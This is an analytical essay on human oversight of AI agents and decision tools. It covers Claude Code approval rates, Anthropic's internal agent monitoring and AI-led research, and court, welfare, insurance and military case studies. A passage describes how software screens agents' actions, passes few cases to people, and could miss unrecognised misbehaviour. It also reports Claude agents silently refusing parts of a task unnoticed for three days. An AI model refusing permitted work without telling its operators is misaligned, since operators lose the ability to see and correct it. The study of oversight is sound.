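They are probably right, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The company's experiment, in which about six in seven paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, is better evidence.

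The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. If people refuse only what they have looked into, as Aghion and Tirole assume, users looked into at least 39% of the plans. For permission prompts the minimum is 3%, which is consistent with users reading every command carefully or reading almost none of them.

Some of the rejected plans were probably close to what the user wanted and needed only a small change, but someone who asks for a small change has usually read the plan. Plans are easier to judge than commands because they describe the work in terms of what the user wants. A user who sees a command to edit a particular file learns very little about whether the shop will treat its customers as she wants. Refusing a plan also wastes little work because the agent hasn't started, whereas refusing after several hours discards everything done in that time.

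The 97% figure covers only the prompts that still appear, and many users have reduced how many they see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which permits nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

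Writing a rule in advance can be a better decision than approving two hundred prompts in a row, because the user decides once and with some thought. But she has to know what the rule covers. A user who lets an agent run Python without asking, because she is tired of approving harmless calculations, has also allowed it to delete her database, and she may not realize it.

Users who manually approve an agent's actions still let some harmful ones through. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, about as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions where an automated check replaced the approval prompts, 2.4% did. Both percentages describe only flagged sessions, and the two groups of users may have been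 doing different work, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

In October Anthropic announced that the automated check, already the default for most Claude Code customers, would become the default in most Claude apps. Future approval rates will therefore come mainly from people who chose to keep approving, which will make the rates even harder to compare with the 97%.

### Planning and execution

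Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring who decides. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then credited each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

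This division looks like a sensible one between a client and a builder, and it will reassure anyone who thinks that setting the goal makes a person the decision-maker. But the averages count all decisions equally, and they may leave out decisions that nobody mentions. The developer's agent chose the refund rule by writing a few ordinary lines of code. A model reading the transcript would probably have classed that choice as execution, if it had listed it at all, though for the shop's customers it is a decision about what the shop does.

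Crediting a decision to one party is also difficult. Suppose Claude offers three approaches and recommends one, which the user accepts. The model might reasonably credit her with a planning decision because she made the final choice. But Claude had already narrowed the options to three, and she may have had no view until she saw them.

Claude took more actions per instruction when it made more of the decisions. On average, each user message led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. The number of actions was about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Reading 2,400 words takes ten minutes at 240 words a minute, and a typical session has about four such exchanges.

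The people who delegated the most were often those best able to judge the result. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task, not in programming, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if she can't write the script. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice. Sessions rated novice ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% at each level from intermediate up.

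Part of this pattern comes from the method. Expertise and success are both judged from the same transcript, and the expertise rating depends on how precisely users give directions, what they ask Claude to verify and who corrects whom. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. The developer's session had passing tests and ended in her approval, so the session, including its refund rule, would very likely have counted as a verified success.

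The difference in what happens after something goes wrong is easier to trust. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An expert can reject one part and ask for a specific replacement, but a novice who can't say what is wrong can do little except accept the result or give up.

These figures cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic excluded sessions in which software starts the agent and no person is present, which it says make up a substantial share of activity. People presumably make a smaller share of the decisions in those sessions, at least while the agent is running.

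### Half a million lines in eleven days

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code exaggerate productivity, but they are a good measure of a reviewer's workload, because the reviewer has to read them whether or not they are productive. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours a day to review the same share.

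Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The rest, which the original human reviewers missed, would have got past the automated reviewer too.

An extreme case is the 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, by its creator, Jarred Sumner. (To port software is to rewrite it for a different language or system while keeping what it does.) The port came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. If a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, reading them once takes about 1,340 hours, or more than thirty working weeks. One person who did nothing but read for eleven eight-hour days could get through about 35,000 lines, or 6.6% of the total, and would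 have roughly a one in fifteen chance of seeing a mistake that sat in a single place.

At the same speed, the developer would have needed 30 hours to read her 12,000 lines, and she could have found the time if it had mattered enough. Doing the same for Bun would have required about fifteen full-time readers.

The engineer may still have been deciding what the software does. A port is unusually easy to check without reading the code, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. An engineer can compare the two on the same inputs, as the developer could have done with her refund software, and can reuse tests people wrote for the old version before any agent was involved. People's earlier decisions also settle most of the questions an agent would otherwise have to answer. If the old refund software had a rule for duplicate requests, an instruction to port it would have carried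 the rule over, whereas the instruction to replace it left the agent free to choose.

Two programs can give identical answers to ten thousand ordinary requests even if one has a security hole that only an attacker would look for. In this part of the work, the engineer is in much the same position as the developer.

### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases

AI laboratories have gone further than most companies in delegating work to agents, including some of the work of building the next AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs, using Epoch AI's levels. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. A human still supervises at this level, which is level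 4. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and relied largely on its own models for the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. Slack messages may also be biased, because an engineer is more likely to announce that Claude fixed something than to mention the time spent checking it. But such errors can't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

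Work records are at least better evidence than staff impressions. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the company's staff survey on model use gave little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions.

It is hard to see how people could provide the supervision that the "leads" level requires when agents make so many decisions. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. The platform's agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Reviewing each one for 20 seconds would take over five million hours, a month's work for about 35,000 people. Instead, software checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

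A separate system checks the agents' activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. If so, between one in a million and one in two million transcripts reach a person this way.

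These 50 cases are only part of the supervision. The system looks for dangerous behaviour, and the engineers who start the agents presumably check the results. But in the monitoring, software decides which cases are serious enough for a person to review, so misbehaviour of a kind the software doesn't recognise would never reach a person this way.

Engineers can also miss what their own agents are doing. According to a summary on Webull, a brokerage that carries company news, Anthropic reported that Claude agents had refused parts of a task without their operators noticing. A manual review found the refusals three days later. The operators could have overruled the agents at any time had they known about the refusals. This is a single case, and the summary gives few details.

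### Choosing the next experiment

AI laboratories often respond to worries about delegation by pointing out that people still set the direction. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic tried to measure how long people will remain better at this. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that sent the session off course for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

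Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

The 64% comes from moments where Anthropic already knew that the researcher's choice could have been better. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison of Claude's judgment with a researcher's. When it ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

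How often a model's suggestion would be better overall depends on how common the detours are. If one moment in ten is a detour, and if both percentages apply to the same model, its suggestion would be better about 24% of the time. It would be better more than half the time only if more than two thirds of all moments were detours. Detours are surely less common than that, though nobody has published a count.

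The judging also favoured the model on the original set, because the judge knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour but could only guess where the untried alternative would have led. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models faced similar conditions. With 129 moments, though, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

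Anthropic identified the detours only afterwards. At the time, a wrong turn may look much like a good idea to the researcher. To get the model's advice before she goes wrong, she would have to either consult it at every step or guess when its advice is worth having.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

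If setting the goals is enough to be in charge, people remained in charge of this project. They also had a numerical score, so they could judge the agents' success without following each experiment. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so a high score didn't quite mean that the researchers had what they wanted. Most research has no such score. Kirgis and colleagues needed people who had spent months on the same questions to identify the problems in their agents' two papers.

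OpenAI has made a similar claim about direction. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". There is no particular reason to doubt this, but how much control it gives people depends on where the options come from. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. If a research director picks from a shortlist that a model drew up, the model has the same kind of power over her choice as the program that shortlisted job applicants had over the manager's.

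The closest thing to outside evidence on these claims is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

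This fits the laboratories' account that people still direct the research. But if the same people are choosing the direction, they have about half as long as before for each step. They may cope well, since agents now do much of the work that used to fill their days. They may also start accepting the agents' suggestions about direction for the same reason that users accept permission prompts. A record of which project went ahead would not show whether people chose the direction themselves or accepted an agent's suggestion.

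Outsiders will find it hard to tell because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish a report with its own analysis in the coming weeks.

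## What users say about how much they decide

Researchers have also asked users directly, but users can answer some questions more reliably than others. The developer at the online shop could say fairly reliably whether she opened the files. She would find it harder to say how different the code would have been without her, and she couldn't mention the refund rule, because she doesn't know it exists.

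### How much people hand over

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. They described going back and forth with Claude and checking its output, particularly when mistakes would be serious.

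Anthropic warns that respondents may have understood "fully delegate" in different ways. For example, an engineer might have Claude write 70% of her code, all of which she glances over. She fully delegates 70% of her code if the phrase allows light oversight, and none if it means handing over work without any check, but she decides the same amount in both cases.

Staff said they kept high-level thinking and design choices that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. Many said this boundary keeps moving, and design and planning did rise from 1% to 10% of their Claude Code use between February and August 2025. One engineer compared the change to his use of Google Maps. At first he used it only for routes he didn't know. Now he uses it for his daily commute, and when it suggests a different way he takes it and will "just trust that it considered all options". He has stopped considering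 the route himself, even though Google Maps, which was Karnofsky's example of a tool, has not been turned into an agent.

The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic suspects that staff overstated how much Claude helps them. But the pressure to please an employer probably encouraged them to understate how much of Claude's work they accept unchecked, since few engineers would want to admit that they merge code unread.

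They also date from the time of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Staff would probably give a higher figure for delegation now, after the eightfold rise in merged code and the growth in the share of research that Claude leads. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to infer from the rise in merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa 2026). This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Kwa also disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had, which is more informative about the human's role than a percentage of delegated work would be.

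### Keeping the skill to check

Some of Anthropic's staff worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. One person worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to write code unaided.

Their explanation of how the loss happens is plausible. An engineer who tracks down a fault by hand reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to it, and so learns how the system works. When Claude takes her straight to the fault, she learns less of this. She may need that knowledge later, when Claude proposes something like the design that one security engineer called "really smart in the dangerous way". Only someone with experience would recognise such a design as a problem.

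Other staff were relaxed about losing skills. One expected them to come back if needed, and another argued that worrying about getting rusty assumes that programming will return to how it was before. That is a good answer for someone worried about having to write code again, but not for someone who has to judge code. A few engineers did some tasks without Claude to maintain their skills.

A survey can show that people have this worry, but it is a poor way to find out whether they are right. An engineer who can no longer spot dangerous designs won't know that she is missing them. Her employer would learn more by giving her the same kind of flawed design to review every year.

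### From doing to checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 real examples of generative AI use from 319 people in various occupations who used it at work at least once a week. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of these examples, or 59%.

Users were less likely to report thinking critically when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task. For each extra point of confidence, on a scale from one to five, the odds of reporting critical thinking were roughly half as high. If someone had a 60% chance of reporting it at a confidence of three, the chance would be about 43% at four and 27% at five. Users with more confidence in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the output were more likely to report critical thinking, though these links were weaker.

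Lee and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish whether trust in AI makes people think less. People trust AI more with easy jobs, which need less thought, so the trust may not be the cause. One participant, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, said critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". That may have been a sound judgment about a small job.

Participants said their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into their own work. Lee and colleagues call the broader change a move from execution to "stewardship", in which the worker states what she wants, steers the AI and assesses the result while remaining accountable for it. A nurse, for example, checked a ChatGPT leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. A worker like her still makes the decision, because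 she has an independent source and knows how to use it.

Fifty-eight participants described difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. A sales representative with a daily quota said he used AI to save time and had little chance to think about the result. Reports from people in his position are valuable on this point because they know they aren't checking and can give reasons, such as a quota, that an approval log wouldn't record.

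One result fits awkwardly with the move to checking. In 55% of the examples where the question applied, participants said that evaluating and quality-checking took less effort with AI than without it, and in about 16% they said it took more. AI may have made checking easier, as when it corrects the spelling of someone writing in a second language, or people may have checked less. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused an easier task with less effort spent on thinking, often when they were satisfied with the answer. Satisfied users have the least reason to look for mistakes, so their reports of how hard they looked may also be the least reliable.

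Only six of the 319 participants described setting a goal as part of their critical thinking, while 125 described checking the output against objective criteria. Lee and colleagues had introduced critical thinking with examples such as checking an email's tone and verifying code, which probably prompted people to write about checks. The small number who mentioned goals therefore doesn't mean that the others left the goals to the AI.

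### How much involvement people want

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs, and asked 52 AI experts about the same 844 tasks. Both groups used a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. At H3 the human and the AI work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the AI needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement.

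Workers most often chose H3 in 47 of the 104 occupations. They chose a higher level than experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for the remaining quarter. Experts put most tasks at H1 in 16 occupations, including computer programming. Editors were the only workers who mostly chose H5.

Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level of agency they desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who wants to hand off a task but expects the AI to do it badly would choose H4. When the researchers asked separately how much workers wanted an AI to do the whole task for them, the average answer was favourable for 46.1% of tasks. Part of the gap between workers and experts is therefore a disagreement about what AI can do, and the experts agreed only moderately with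 one another. The answers come from early 2025. If experts now think that less human involvement is necessary and workers haven't changed their minds, the gap has grown.

Some workers want control for its own sake. People in the arts and media were especially opposed to automation, and one said AI could help with research but "I create my design by myself". Workers were also less keen to automate a task if they enjoyed it or feared losing their jobs. Both are good reasons to want involvement, but they don't show that it would improve the work.

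The scale also measures how much a person contributes, which is different from how much she decides. A clerk who photographs every receipt for an expenses program supplies input the program needs but decides nothing. A shop owner who writes "if two refund requests conflict, pay the larger" and leaves the rest to an agent has given minimal input but has decided the refund rule.

### Misjudging one's own part

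To know how much she contributed, a person has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The clearest evidence that people find this hard is about speed, and it is already dated. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a virtual coin toss determined whether they could use AI.

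The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The measured times came from the developers' own reports on each task, so they could say how long a task had taken. They misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, even though they had just done about half of their tasks without it.

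METR (2026), whose researchers ran that trial, began a larger one in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part before and 4% less for new ones, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. So the 2025 trial no longer shows that AI slows experts down, but it still shows that they can be wrong about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

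The tasks these developers withheld or left undone are better evidence of how readily they could give up AI than a questionnaire would be. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay may also have contributed to their reluctance, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50.

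People's estimates have some value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The developers apparently had some sense of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

Later figures depend heavily on who is asked and what they are asked. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected, or overcorrected,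 for it.

Session logs don't show how long a task would have taken without AI, so that time still has to be estimated. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate it from 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound.

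A developer could misjudge how fast she worked and still be right that the design was hers. But experiments closer to the question also give reasons to doubt users' accounts of their own role. Shaw and Nave's participants grew more confident when they had a chatbot that was often wrong, and Douer and Meyer's students based their sense of how much they had contributed mainly on how good they thought the classifier was.

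### When an employer relies on the answers

Companies also use their staff's impressions as evidence about safety. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It relied mainly on their answers to conclude that the model couldn't automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer. Staff also read on the form that the survey was a main input to "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

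Five of the sixteen participants at first chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that one of the five never directly answered the question and that Anthropic counted this as a no. The others may have had good reasons to revise their answers, and METR had no sign of strong pressure on them. But following up only with people who gave worrying answers can lower the number of such answers and cannot raise it. Based on other evidence, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about this model.

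### Asking better questions

Surveys are good evidence of what operators believe and want, and often of why they skip a check. Researchers need other methods to measure whether those checks work and whether an operator's judgment changed the outcome. For example, they can plant errors and have operators write down their own answers before seeing the tool's.

Understanding is easier to test by asking, as long as the question is about the work rather than the operator. Just after the developer clicked "approve", someone could have asked her what the shop would now pay a customer who sent two requests for the same order with different amounts. She might not have known, even if she rated her understanding of the change at six out of seven. To ask that question, though, the questioner would first have had to find the rule in twelve thousand lines of code, or get the agent to list the choices it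 had made and trust that the list was complete.

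## Field studies and case reports from courts, welfare offices, insurers, armies and chess

Courts and welfare offices often record both what a tool recommended and what the human then decided. Researchers have used these records to count how often people overruled a score in real cases, and sometimes to check whether they were right to do so. The scores come from simple statistical formulas, far weaker than current AI, but the decisions sent people to prison or sent social workers to their homes.

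### Judges and risk scores

A risk score estimates how likely someone is to reoffend or miss a court date, from facts such as age and past convictions. In the early 2000s Virginia began giving such scores to judges who sentenced nonviolent offenders. A low score came with a recommendation, which the judge could ignore, to divert the offender to an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

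The recommendation still influenced judges. Offenders who scored just below the cut-off were much like those who scored just above it, except that they got the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Judges departed from the tool most consistently in favor of young defendants. The formula rates young people as risky because they reoffend more, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that if judges had fully followed the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It rose by 4 points, about a quarter of that amount.

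These judges could depart from the formula without thinking it was wrong about risk, because they also cared about blame, which the formula left out. Their independence didn't obviously make the public safer, since there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell after courts adopted the scores. But the formula may not have been very useful, because even a version that Stevenson and Doleac built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less as the years passed.

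A judge who agrees with a score might have reached the same view without it, so the rate of agreement doesn't measure the tool's influence. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, solved this problem. At a first hearing, a judge either releases an arrestee on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or demands cash bail. Court staff gave the judge a printout with risk scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 1,891 cases. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without a printout and in 705 of the 948 cases with one.

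In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the tool's recommendations with the judge's decisions, both in cases where the judge had seen the recommendation and in cases where the judge had not.

| | Judge without the printout | Judge with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
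| Harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the tool about three times in four after seeing its printout and about seven times in ten without it, so the printout changed only about six decisions in a hundred. The first figure alone would overstate how often the judge followed the tool.

Checking whether the judge was right to disagree is harder, because nobody knows what people who had to post bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's error rates in cases with and without the printout. Because the case number determined which cases got one, the unknown part should be the same in both groups and cancel out. They found that the printout did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the tool every time would have been less accurate than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because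 it would have meant bail for more people who didn't need it. A large language model, from 2024 at the latest, also did worse than the judge.

The tool used only the arrestee's criminal history and age, while the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the arrestee's job, family and time in the area.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

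In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. It labels the riskiest reports "mandatory", but screeners can still drop them with a supervisor's approval. After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had made the software read some parts of families' records as zero, so some scores were wrong.

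De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the software should have displayed. Screeners had investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those that had the label because of the fault, a modest difference. Some of the families flagged by mistake may have needed a visit anyway, since a wrong score doesn't mean that a child was safe.

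Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the screeners' suspicions were often justified.

After the launch, screeners investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before. They investigated these cases about equally often whether the displayed score was high or far too low, which suggests that the displayed score didn't cause the whole increase. Perhaps the screeners had learned from the software which kinds of family history to take seriously, and then looked for them themselves.

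De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the screeners could correct the software. They had heard the call, and they had the access and time to open the full records that the software was misreading. They had also learned the job without a score. People hired later won't have had that practice, and the study can't show whether they would do as well. The software gave no reasons for its scores, which may also have helped, because a plausible summary, like the one the developer at the shop had, might have persuaded screeners not to open the records.

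### Clerks who changed almost nothing

From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles after a computer-based interview. The profile determined which help the person could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that the system excluded many people from job-market programmes and gave them no right of appeal.

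Clerks were supposed to act as a safeguard by changing profiles they thought were wrong. They are usually reported to have changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170. Writers on the system, including the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon, attribute this figure to the labour ministry's statistics.

No trial has measured how often the clerks would have chosen the same profile without seeing the software's answer. But two experienced clerks judging the same people separately would very likely disagree about more than one person in 170, so the clerks must often have accepted profiles they wouldn't have chosen. HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. Critics also blamed a lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the computer was objective.

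The official count could miss some of the clerks' influence. The interview had fixed answers, with 22 options for a person's main obstacle to returning to work. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have steered the person to a different answer, and the statistics would show full agreement with the software.

### Doctors who signed refusals in batches

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal company documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm called PxDx checked each test or treatment against the conditions for which Cigna considered it acceptable. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening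 the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. A former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an administrative hassle and require hiring many more doctors.

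If this account is right, the people who decided which claims to refuse were not the people who signed the refusals. In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that this would add more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. They acknowledged that customers would be unhappy, but added the test. The officials weighed reasons and could have chosen otherwise, so they made a real decision, though about claims that nobody had submitted yet.

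A list made in advance can't take account of one patient's history. ProPublica described a doctor whose own physician ordered a $350 blood test because of his persistent bone pain. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so this kind of review would be rare.

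Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It says the system speeds up payment for routine tests. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a California lawsuit, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal, and could be quick because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. That would be a reasonable defence for claims that depend only on whether a code matches a policy, but it is weaker for patients like the man with bone pain.

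The California court dismissed the main claim, for unpaid benefits, but let two others proceed, for breach of fiduciary duty and violation of the state's unfair-competition law. Two named plaintiffs remain after *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed a third in August. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the plaintiffs expect to ask the court on 29 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of a larger class. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. As of late August both sides were still gathering evidence, so no trial had tested either account of how the doctors worked.

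### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Progressive Hub, which republished the article, his sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such systems. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one of them said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing.

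In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, an officer said that staff had checked the system's output at first but later confirmed only that the target was a man, which they could usually do by listening to a voice. This check catches a mistake only if the system has marked a woman.

The officers had some evidence for trusting the system. Ynetnews reports that, according to the sources, the intelligence unit had checked a random sample of Lavender's output and put its accuracy at 90%, and the army then approved its extensive use. If that figure held, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly. Whoever approved the system on those terms decided to accept that error rate, and the officer with 20 seconds only applied it. The 90% figure also measures only whether a person was a militant, not whether a particular attack was lawful, which depends partly on who else was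 in the building.

The army rejected this account. In a statement quoted by Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the army as denying that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. The army also said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that striking it is lawful.

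The two accounts contradict each other about whether the system identified suspects. Both could be right about how targets were reviewed, because the army could have had a rule requiring an independent examination while officers under pressure to produce targets spent 20 seconds on it.

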